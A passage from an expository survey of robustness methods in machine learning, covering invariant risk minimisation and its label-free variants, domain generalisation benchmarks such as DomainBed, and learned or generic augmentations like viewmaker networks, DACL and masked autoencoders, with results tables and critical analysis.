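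Even with good labels, the guarantees are modest. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers only linear models and requires about *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* environments, where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* is the rank of the representation (roughly, how many independent features it keeps). With 100 inputs and rank 10, that is 100 environments, although two were enough in their experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that nearly satisfies the penalty because it matches the ideal stable predictor on all but a small fraction of the training data. In a new environment far enough from the old ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on most inputs. The paper does not prove that training would find this predictor.

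### Coloured digits

Researchers usually test IRM on MNIST digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. The data follow process A, with shape as the invariant feature and colour as the spurious one. In the test data, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 17.1% test accuracy and IRM reached 66.9%. A model that saw only grey digits reached 73.0%, and no rule based on shape can be expected to exceed 75%.

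Several methods aim for the same result without environment labels. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) is based on the observation that a network learns a spurious feature only if that feature is easier to learn than the intended one. In its version of the coloured digits, which has no label noise, colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise these digits scored 50.3% on a test set without the correlation, against 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. When the task was to recognise the colour, the same correlation barely lowered accuracy (99.97% against 100%). *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry. A network trained to detect disease also learned to identify the source of the X-ray, but one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning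 to detect disease.

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. The first is biased on purpose. Its loss is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label and *q* is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*, so examples that the network already gets right count for more, which reinforces whatever it learned first. With *q* = 0.5, an example with *p* = 0.81 has nine times the weight of one with *p* = 0.01. The second network trains on the same data with the weights

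$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the losses of the biased and the second network on example *x*. Examples that only the biased network gets wrong have weights close to 1. With a correlation of 99.5%, the method raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. That is slightly above the 59.7% of group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with larger errors and had the colour labels. Nam and colleagues are open about the assumption behind this, which they call a cheaper but generic form of human knowledge.

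*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) constructs the missing environments instead. Its method, EIIL, starts with an ordinary model, keeps it fixed, and searches for the division of the training data into two groups that maximises this model's IRM penalty. It then trains a new model on the two groups with IRM or a similar method. If the ordinary model relied entirely on colour, the best division puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. These groups differ far more than the true environments, in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. This probably explains why EIIL reached 68.4% on the coloured digits when IRM, with the true environments, reached 65.5%.

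EIIL also helped on harder data. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO, which was given the true groups. On a large dataset for detecting toxic online comments, accuracy on the worst identity group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. But in the comments experiment, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

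### The same data with colour as the stable feature

Lin and colleagues also tested these methods on coloured digits with the roles of colour and shape swapped. They built this second dataset from process B, with colour as the invariant feature and shape as the spurious one, so that the pooled training data look the same as before. In the test data, shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

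| Method | Environment labels | Shape stable: training | Shape stable: test | Colour stable: training | Colour stable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| IRM | yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | no | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Stable feature only | no | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

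Only IRM did well on both versions. In the table's training columns, each method without environment labels has nearly the same accuracy on the two versions, as one would expect if it learned nearly the same rule from both. Whether that rule then works depends on which version the experimenter built, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues.

Each of these methods therefore depends on a guess about which feature is stable. Ordinary training succeeds if the feature that predicts best on the pooled data, here colour, is stable, while EIIL succeeds if the feature an ordinary model relies on is unstable. Creager and colleagues had found this dependence themselves by varying the label noise. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, shape predicted better than colour, so the ordinary model learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed.

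LfF is based on the guess that the feature a network learns first is spurious. Its results look more like those of ordinary training, since it evidently still relied on colour in both versions. The label noise is one possible reason, because some examples that the biased network gets wrong are mislabelled, and giving them more weight teaches the second network nothing useful.

These guesses are often right on natural data, as the Waterbirds result suggests. Backgrounds tend to be easier to learn than birds. Creager and colleagues got better environments on Waterbirds from a reference model that they had not fully trained, which they attribute to the early learning of easy features such as background colour. But knowing that such a guess suits a new dataset requires some knowledge of that dataset.

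### Time and place as a cheap substitute for labels

The alternative that Lin and colleagues propose, ZIN, uses a side variable *Z* recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns a function ρ that divides the examples softly into *K* groups on the basis of *Z* alone, and solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

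The term in brackets compares the shared classifier ω with a classifier ω_k fitted to group *k* alone. If the separate classifier does better, the representation contains a feature whose relation to the label differs between groups. The maximisation searches for the grouping with the largest differences, and the minimisation removes the features that cause them.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under two main conditions and some technical assumptions, the method finds the invariant features, and that it fails if either condition is broken. First, the side variable must not add information about the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, the side variable must allow some grouping that shows the feature to be unstable. The first condition rules out grouping examples by the label itself, such as separating the sick from the healthy. It also rules out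 freely assigning individual training examples to groups, as EIIL does.

The results are encouraging when the side variable is well chosen. In one task, a model trained on houses built up to 1950 predicts the prices of newer houses, relative to other houses of the same year. With the year of construction as *Z*, ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.33, against 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.45 for IRM with decades as environments. In another task, a model classifies land cover from satellite data and is tested in Africa, which is missing from the training data. Using latitude and longitude as *Z* raised accuracy there from 58.3% to 66.1%, but lowered it on the continents in the training data from 75.9% to 72.2%. Using climate variables as *Z* gave only 62.5% in Africa. Lin and colleagues explain that climate carries information of its own about land cover, which breaks the first condition.

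A third task was to detect smiles in portraits where smiling correlates with gender. With one extra annotation (such as whether the person looks young), accuracy on the worst group stayed at 47.6%. Seven annotations raised it to 67.3%, and IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%. Such annotations take more human work to collect than a time stamp. Choosing *Z* also requires a view of how it relates to the label, which cannot be learned from the data alone. ZIN therefore still needs some domain-specific knowledge, though less than a list of environments requires.

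### DomainBed

Coloured digits are an artificial case in which the designer knows that a stable feature exists. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested such methods on more realistic tasks under equal conditions. They compared nine methods on DomainBed, a collection they built of seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, or wildlife cameras in different places. They tried 20 random settings of each method's hyperparameters, the constants such as λ that are not learned in training. Including three repetitions of everything, they trained 45,900 networks.

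The paper compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out one training environment at a time. The third uses data from the test environment, which is unfair but shows what the method could do with perfect tuning.

| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
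| One training environment left out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD both push the representations from different environments towards the same distribution. The figures are averages over all seven datasets, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that no method ever could.

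IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from the coloured digits, where it reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% (averaged over the three environments, each serving as the test in turn). On the other six datasets, ordinary training was 1.8 points better on average. When the models were tuned without access to the test environment, IRM lost its advantage on the coloured digits too, scoring 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training. The reason is easy to see when the reversed environment is the test. On held-out training data, a model that follows colour is right 85% of the time and one that follows shape 75%, so tuning for accuracy on that data selects the colour-following model, which fails on the test.

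*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate what existing methods can do, because spurious correlations in the validation data mislead the tuning. This is a fair objection about the methods' potential, but users face the same problem, since they have no data from the new environment either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that any such rule needs assumptions about the new data. For this reason, the published successes of IRM on coloured digits are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Creager and colleagues, who reused settings that earlier authors had found with some validation samples, call their own results an optimistic view.

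Even ordinary training in DomainBed used some domain-specific knowledge. It beat the best earlier published results on four standard datasets, for example scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work on two of the datasets used ResNet-18), careful tuning and strong augmentation. The augmentations included colour changes and occasional conversion to grey, which imitate some of the differences between photographs and drawings.

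### Newer benchmarks

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ordinary training, and tuned all of them on data from the training environments. They concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently the best.

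The results in their own tables are better than the first half of that verdict suggests. MOOSA reached 78.2% in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. SimMMDG reached 68.1% in recognising kitchen activities from video, sound and motion, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. All methods used the same network architecture within each task, so a better architecture does not explain these gains. But in judging the sentiment of spoken opinions, the best method beat ordinary training by less than one point.

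A method that does best on one task can do worse than ordinary training on another. MBCD was the best method on kitchen activities from video and sound, but came last on motor faults, slightly below ordinary training. On motor faults, every method also scored far below the 99.9% reached by a model trained in the test environment.

Many of these multimodal methods look for features that are stable across environments, but also balance the inputs against one another or train the network to predict one input from another. *MMDG-Bench* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate these contributions. It starts with ordinary training, adds a fixed set of components for combining video, sound and motion, and then adds methods meant for unseen environments. It does this with convolutional networks and again with transformers.

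| Training | Actions by people, animals and cartoons | Kitchen activities |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, ordinary training | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| + multimodal components | 71.8% | 66.3% |
| + best method for unseen environments | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| Transformers, ordinary training | 78.9% | 61.2% |
| + multimodal components | 79.9% | 66.4% |
| + best method for unseen environments | 80.3% | 69.1% |

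On the first dataset, changing the networks and their pretraining raised the score by 13.4 points, by far the largest gain, but on kitchen activities the same change lowered it by 0.8 points. The multimodal components added between 1.0 and 6.3 points, and the methods for unseen environments added between 0.3 and 2.7. This last range overstates the methods' benefit, because the best of several methods and the better order of combining the components were chosen after seeing the test results. Two of the means reported by Zhan and colleagues also differ from the average of their component scores, one by a full point, so the smallest gains may not be real.

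Another response to the weak results is to require less stability. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that a feature may be useful in photographs and paintings but not in sketches, and that requiring stability in every environment discards it. They prove that if a representation must have the same distribution for each class in every environment, adding environments can only reduce the information about the class that the best such representation keeps. Their network has several parts, called experts, and they align each one only across the environments it mainly serves. They report better results than strong baselines on DomainBed datasets. The theorem alone does not show that the lost information was worth keeping, since some of it may come from spurious features. The method also still requires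 an environment label for each training example.

### A stability objective on top of CLIP

The clearest separation between the effect of a stability objective and that of pretraining comes from Ruan and colleagues, whose theory asks for representations that take the same set of values in every environment. To approximate this they designed the contrastive adversarial domain (CAD) bottleneck, a term that they add to a contrastive loss. For an image with representation *z*, the term is

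$$-\log \frac{\sum_{x' \,\in\, \text{other environments}} \exp(z'^{\top} z)}{\sum_{x'' \,\in\, \text{whole batch}} \exp(z''^{\top} z)}$$

where *z*′ and *z*″ are the representations of other images in the batch. The term is small if the images most similar to this one come from other environments, as when the nearest neighbours of a sketched dog are photographs of dogs. If sketches form a cluster of their own, it is large. An older approach trains a second network to identify the environment from the representation, and trains the encoder to defeat it. CAD needs no second network, which avoids a notoriously unstable form of training.

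Both approaches require an environment label for every training image. Ruan and colleagues also derived a version of CAD that uses class labels, and an entropy bottleneck that needs no environment labels. They applied CAD to CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and tested the result with a linear probe on four DomainBed datasets.

| Model | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
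| Ordinary training | 77.6% | 86.7% | 66.4% | 41.3% | 68.0% |
| CLIP | 80.7% | 93.7% | 79.9% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| CLIP + CAD | 81.4% | 94.7% | 80.2% | 54.1% | 77.6% |
| DINO + CAD | 69.6% | 76.1% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 59.1% |

CLIP with CAD beat the best earlier DomainBed results on all four datasets. It outperformed ordinary training by an average of 9.6 points, but 8.8 of those came from replacing the model with CLIP and 0.8 from CAD. CAD's gains were consistent but small, ranging from 0.3 to 1.3 points. With DINO, an encoder that learned from images without captions, the same objective and environment labels gave results well below ordinary training on every dataset. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions, which tend to describe a dog in similar words whether it appears in a photograph or a drawing. CLIP and DINO also learned from different collections of images, so this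 comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the captions.

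## Can a model learn its own distortions in place of expert ones?

Invariant risk minimisation learns what to ignore by comparing environments. Augmentations supply similar information more directly. Recolouring training photographs, for example, trains the encoder to ignore colour. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the choice of augmentation determines what information the encoder keeps.

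They model each input as *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is content, *s* is style and *f* is invertible. An augmentation keeps the content and changes some of the style, which gives a second view *x̃* = *f*(*c*, *s̃*). The encoder *g* then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The squared distance is zero when both views get the same representation. An encoder could achieve this by giving every input the same representation, so the objective also rewards a high entropy *H*, meaning that the representations spread out over the available space. If every style variable changes at least occasionally, the encoder outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, and some smoothness conditions hold, then every smooth solution contains all of the content and none of the style. The SimCLR loss approximates this objective when batches are very large.

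"Content" in this theorem means whatever the augmentation never changes. Colour is therefore part of the content under cropping alone and becomes style if the augmentation also recolours the image. In tests on computer-generated images, the encoder reliably recovered the object's class only when von Kügelgen and colleagues combined crops with colour distortion.

This also shows how augmentations get around the impossibility result for pooled data. In the two-feature example, a distortion that alters the scanner's mark but not the shadow on the lung would determine which feature the encoder should keep. But someone has to know to alter the mark. Several methods try to avoid needing that knowledge by learning the distortions, mixing examples together, or hiding parts of the input.

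### Viewmaker networks

In *Viewmaker Networks*, Tamkin and colleagues train a second network, the viewmaker, to produce the distortions. It takes an input *x* and some random noise δ, and outputs a perturbation of the same size as the input. The training program scales this perturbation to a fixed total size and adds it to the input. Two draws of the noise give two different views, and the encoder learns to match them with the usual SimCLR loss. Training alternates between the networks, with the encoder *E* adjusting to lower the loss and the viewmaker *V* adjusting to raise it:

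$$\max_{V}\,\min_{E}\ \mathcal{L}\big(E(x+p_1),\,E(x+p_2)\big), \qquad p_i = \epsilon\, n\,\frac{V(x,\delta_i)}{\lVert V(x,\delta_i)\rVert_1}$$

Here *n* is the number of values in the input and ε is the distortion budget. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.05 allows a total change of 153.6. The viewmaker can use this to shift every value by 0.05, or to change only about 154 values from 0 to 1. Without a limit, it could erase the image and leave the encoder nothing to learn. The networks compete much as in adversarial training, but the purpose is to create a useful learning task.

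Tamkin and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A linear probe reached 84.5% accuracy with learned views and 86.2% with the SimCLR distortions. Across twelve image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the learned views did better on five and the expert views on seven. This is a good result for a method that cannot crop and resize an image, which Chen and colleagues found to be the most important distortion. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the viewmaker with random noise of the same total size, accuracy fell to 52.0%, so the form of the perturbation matters.

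Cropping relies on knowledge about images, because matching two crops of a photograph makes sense only if its different parts reveal that they belong together. In another experiment, Tamkin and colleagues removed this connection by replacing each quarter of every training image with the corresponding quarter of another image. Encoders trained on these patchworks and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached 68.8% accuracy with learned views and 63.3% with expert views. The researchers suggest that medical and satellite images may resemble the patchworks in this respect, because their important content often occupies one small area.

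The method still has settings that someone must choose. Tamkin and colleagues tried three budgets on CIFAR-10 and kept the best. *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (2023) points out that the viewmaker also needs an objective that is differentiable throughout. It introduces Divmaker, a variant for satellite-style images with many colour bands, which explicitly rewards diversity among the views.

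### The corruption test

Most of the experiments in *Viewmaker Networks* measure accuracy on undamaged data. The test of robustness uses the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

| Training views | Undamaged images | Damaged images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 84.5% | 71.4% | 13.1 points |
| Expert (SimCLR) | 86.2% | 77.1% | 9.1 points |
| Both together | 86.3% | 79.8% | 6.5 points |

Tamkin and colleagues list greater robustness to corruptions among the paper's contributions, but the table supports this only when learned and expert views are combined. Models trained on learned views alone are clearly less robust than those trained on expert views. For the combination, they lowered the viewmaker's distortion budget to 0.01, since two full-strength distortions would probably have made the task too hard.

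They attribute the expert views' lead to the overlap between the SimCLR distortions and those in CIFAR-10-C. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing the blur from the expert views.

### Resemblance between training and test distortions

The best evidence on such overlap comes from classifiers trained with labels. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, start with a small experiment on motion blur. None of their training distortions included blur, yet geometric ones, such as shifting the image, greatly improved accuracy on blurred images, while colour changes did not help. The geometric distortions probably helped because the training procedure also superimposed several shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur. Researchers usually exclude the exact test corruptions from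 training, but this result shows that doing so is not enough to make the test independent.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues take a trained classifier and record how far a distortion *t* moves the numbers in its last hidden layer, averaged over many images. Call this average shift *f*(*t*). The distance between an augmentation scheme and a type of corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

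where *A* is a sample of 100,000 distortions from the scheme and *c* ranges over examples of the corruption. The minimum picks the closest single distortion, because a network needs to see only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random extreme pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost vanished from the mixture.

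They tried all 512 combinations of nine basic image edits. The rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs that an average represents it poorly.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to the standard benchmark, such as sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They adjusted the severity so that a classifier trained with default augmentation had about the same error on the old and new sets. The table shows how many percentage points each of three augmentation schemes cut from that classifier's error.

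| Scheme | ImageNet, standard corruptions | ImageNet, dissimilar corruptions | CIFAR-10, standard corruptions | CIFAR-10, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (edits chosen by automated search) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| AugMix (several edits superimposed) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on the standard corruptions, but Patch Gaussian loses most of its benefit on the dissimilar ones. AugMix keeps more than half, probably because its wider range of distortions is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. These averages depend heavily on which corruptions the test includes. Without the checkerboards and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than default augmentation on the new ImageNet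 test.

The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. Five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation for robustness, including a transformer and a network trained on a very large set of weakly labelled images, showed no consistent rise in error. Training on images repainted in the style of other pictures also helped less on the new corruptions, which fits the explanation less well because such images do not look much like any corruption in either set.

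These findings make Tamkin and colleagues' explanation more credible. The expert views led by 5.7 points on damaged images and 1.7 points on undamaged ones, so overlap between the expert views and the corruptions could account for at most about 4 points of the lead. Testing viewmaker encoders on corruptions unlike the expert views would show how much of those 4 points remains, but neither group did this.

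The same suspicion applies to the gain from combining the two kinds of views, because the combined encoder may have trained on something similar to the test corruptions. Tamkin and colleagues found the gain surprising because learned views have no explicit overlap with the test, but the largest improvements came on noise and frosted-glass blur. A viewmaker adds perturbations to pixels, much as noise does. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur also behaves more like noise than like blur, since it moves pixels at random.

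### Speech and wearable sensors

Learned views help more where experts have had less time to refine their own. Tamkin and colleagues trained encoders on English audiobooks, using either a viewmaker or one of two expert recipes. One recipe changes the sound itself, for example its pitch, and the other hides or adds noise to parts of its spectrogram (a picture of how strong each frequency is over time). They trained linear probes on seven tasks. The learned views beat the better of the two recipes on six of them, and by about 9 points on average. Much of this gain came from recognising spoken digits, where the learned views scored 93.3% and the better recipe 63.9%. Without that task, the average gain is about 5 points.

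The exception was recognising speakers in the audiobooks, where learned views reached 88.3% and expert views 97.1%. On recordings of other speakers from a different collection, the learned views did better (12.1% against 7.8%). Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the audiobook task is easier than it should be, because a model can identify speakers by their microphone or background noise. They suggest that the viewmaker may have found and removed these cues, which would improve robustness, but they did not test this explanation.

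When the task was to recognise activities such as cycling or jumping rope from wearable sensor readings, the best expert views gave 74.6% accuracy. The viewmaker reached 87.4% with the distortion budget used for images and 91.3% with a budget ten times as large. The 87.4% figure is the fairer comparison, because the researchers chose the larger budget by its accuracy on the same data. Another fourfold increase reduced accuracy to 9.1%, about the same as guessing among twelve activities.

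Another experiment used activity labels from only one of seven people. A probe on the pretrained encoder reached 75.1%, compared with 58.3% for a network trained from scratch on the same labels. This is closer to a test of robustness, because a model trained on one person's labels has to generalise to how others move, but the encoder was pretrained on unlabelled data from all seven. With everyone's labels, the network trained from scratch did better, at 97.1% compared with 91.3% for the probe.

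These experiments still used some domain knowledge. The speech encoder's input was log-mel spectrograms, which space frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Tamkin and colleagues also turned the sensor readings into spectrograms.

### When a distortion destroys the answer

According to the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, a good augmentation should preserve whatever a later task needs. Viewmakers often break this rule. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) trained encoders on photographs with added shapes, digits or letters, and on spoken digits with background noise, so that each dataset supported two tasks. The viewmaker learned to scribble over the added digits and draw squares around the shapes, often making them unrecognisable. The encoders still learned both tasks well.

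| Data | Main task, learned views | Main task, expert views | Added feature, learned views | Added feature, expert views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph + shape | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Photograph + digit | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Photograph + letter | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Spoken digit + background sound | 60.8% | 53.6% | 97.0% | 47.2% |

(For the sound data, the expert figures come from whichever of the two recipes did better on that task.)

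The expert views were slightly better on plain photographs, so the learned views seem to help specifically when two features compete. An encoder can match two views by an obvious digit without learning much about the photograph behind it. Destroying the digit in some views forces the encoder to learn about the photograph, and leaving it intact in others lets the encoder learn the digit too. Tamkin and colleagues also showed mathematically that, in a simple linear model, adding noise to the easiest feature can speed up the learning of the others.

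They argue that ordinary practice does not fit the idea of strict invariance either. Researchers could make an encoder ignore hue completely by converting every image to grey, but they prefer to shift the hue at random and keep the colour information. And if brightness changes never affected an image's meaning, a photograph darkened repeatedly until it was black would still mean the same thing.

The theorem is still correct, but these encoders do not meet its conditions. It applies to a perfect solution with exactly as many outputs as content variables. In practice, encoders have far more outputs, and the probe reads a layer before the one the loss acts on, so that layer can retain information that the loss discourages.

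The result is useful for robustness in a limited way. If an encoder has learned only an easy spurious feature, no classifier on top of it can use the real one. If the encoder has learned both, the classifier can use the real feature, but ordinary training on biased labels may still make it rely on the spurious one. Tamkin and colleagues measured accuracy on each task and did not test whether this happens.

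### Mixing examples together

A much simpler way to make a view is to blend an example with another one. Verma, Luong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Domain-Agnostic Contrastive Learning*, present this method as DACL. For an example *x*, they draw another example *x̃* at random and compute

$$x^{+} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{x}$$

The weight λ is a random number between a lower limit, such as 0.9, and 1, so the blend stays closer to *x* than to its partner. This blending is called mixup. Two blends of *x* with different partners form a matching pair, and the encoder trains on them with the SimCLR loss.

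Verma and colleagues chose mixup over random noise because an encoder can remove noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, without learning what the picture shows. Mixup blends in a faint second photograph, which is harder to remove. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model supports this choice. With mixup, the bound on the error for new data depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, which can be much smaller than the number of input values.

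The results for photographs show how far this is from expert augmentation:

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Random noise | 56.1% | 29.8% | 10.2% |
| DACL | 81.3% | 46.5% | 24.6% |
| SimCLR | 93.4% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| SimCLR + DACL | 94.3% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

DACL beats random noise by a wide margin, but its gap to SimCLR grows from 12 points on CIFAR-10 to 49 on ImageNet. A small part of the gap may come from the probes, since only SimCLR's were trained on cropped and flipped images. The widening gap is a reason for caution about viewmakers, because Tamkin and colleagues trained their image encoders only on CIFAR-10 and its patchwork version. A method that almost matches expert views there could still fall far behind on larger and more varied photographs.

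DACL does relatively better where experts have no good distortions to offer. Verma and colleagues imitated tabular data by shuffling the pixels of images and feeding them to a network that doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. On shuffled pictures of clothing, a probe on the DACL encoder reached 81.4%, against 75.8% with random noise and 79.1% for a network trained fully with labels. The data still came from images, so these results are weak evidence of how DACL would perform on a table that mixes, say, ages with postcodes.

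They also applied DACL to graphs, such as molecules and social networks, mixing the graphs' representations because graphs of different sizes cannot be averaged directly. DACL performed about as well as a method designed for graphs. All of these results measure accuracy on data like the training data, not robustness.

### DABS

Researchers can easily claim that their method works in any field when they choose the fields themselves. Tamkin and colleagues designed the DABS benchmark, which has seven set fields, to prevent this. Participants must use the same training objective, main architecture and way of adapting to new tasks in all seven, with data that the benchmark's code prepares. The objective may adapt itself to the data, so a viewmaker would qualify, but participants may not adjust it by hand for each field.

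No existing method worked in all seven fields, so Tamkin and colleagues adapted two. Both operate on embeddings, the vectors that a small input module produces from each word piece or patch of the input. Embeddings can be averaged even when the inputs themselves, such as words, cannot.

E-Mix blends the embeddings of two examples. If the blend is 70% of one and 30% of the other, the encoder must match it to the first with weight 0.7 and to the second with weight 0.3. ShED picks 15% of an example's embeddings, shuffles them among themselves, and trains the network to detect which ones have moved. It generalises ELECTRA, which trains a language model to find words that have been replaced.

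| Field | No pretraining | e-Mix | ShED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.9 | 25.6 | 17.9 |
| English text | 42.3 | 44.1 | 48.4 |
| Speech | 24.9 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
| Multilingual text | 58.1 | 59.9 | 56.2 |
| Wearable sensors | 69.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Images with captions | 51.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |

The scores are averages over linear probes, mostly accuracies in per cent (AUC for X-rays). The changes range from a gain of almost 19 points for ShED on sensors to a small loss on multilingual text. E-Mix, which was derived from image methods, did better on photographs, and ShED, which was derived from a text method, did better on English text. A "generic" objective may therefore still suit the field it came from, even when nothing in its formula is specific to that field.

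DABS measures transfer rather than robustness. In the X-ray field, for example, the encoder trains on one collection of images and is tested on another. But the probe gets labelled examples from the second collection, so it can adjust to the differences.

*Randomized Quantization* (2022) later improved on these baselines with another generic distortion, which divides the range of values into random intervals and replaces all values in an interval with a single one. Pixels of brightness 0.31 and 0.38 may then become identical, while one of 0.72 stays distinct from both. The paper again measures accuracy. It reports clearly better results than mixup-based distortions and the best DABS results of its time for speech, text, images and sensors. The method also compares favourably with image-specific augmentations.

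### Learning what to hide

Masked prediction needs no distorted views, but someone still has to decide what to hide. If a program hides single pixels at random, the network can fill them in from their neighbours, so it learns little. Kaiming He and colleagues avoided this by hiding square patches, which relies on knowing that nearby pixels are related. For a protein or a table of measurements from particle physics, it is much less obvious which values are related.

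Xie, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoders for Domain-Agnostic Self-Supervised Learning*, let the network find these groups itself. They also give a strict definition of "domain-agnostic". A learning process *L* for a network *N* qualifies if

$$L\big(N, \{X^{(1)},\dots,X^{(k)}\}\big) = L\big(N, \{pX^{(1)},\dots,pX^{(k)}\}\big) \quad \text{for every permutation } p$$

where each *X* is a training example and *p* rearranges its values in the same way throughout the dataset. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph identically, the result of training should not change. DACL on shuffled pixels meets this standard. E-Mix and ShED do not, because their input modules cut images into patches of neighbouring pixels.

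SMA, a method from Xie and colleagues, chooses which input values to hide by using attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of a transformer's input influences a computation. In the first layer, each of several queries assigns a score to every input value, and values that depend on one another tend to score highly for the same query. SMA picks some queries at random, adds up their scores for each input value, and hides the values with the highest totals. The network then predicts the hidden values from the rest. Because its attention changes as it learns, the choice of hidden values changes too.

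In three scientific fields, Xie and colleagues compared SMA with random masks and with no pretraining, using fine-tuning throughout:

| Task | No pretraining | Random masks | SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein stability (rank correlation) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Protein fluorescence (rank correlation) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier (AUC) | 0.694 | 0.723 | 0.750 |
| Solubility in water (error, lower is better) | 0.877 | 0.642 | 0.623 |
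| Higgs boson detection, 1,000 labels (accuracy) | 65.3% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Higgs boson detection, 100,000 labels (accuracy) | 74.1% | 76.5% | 77.9% |

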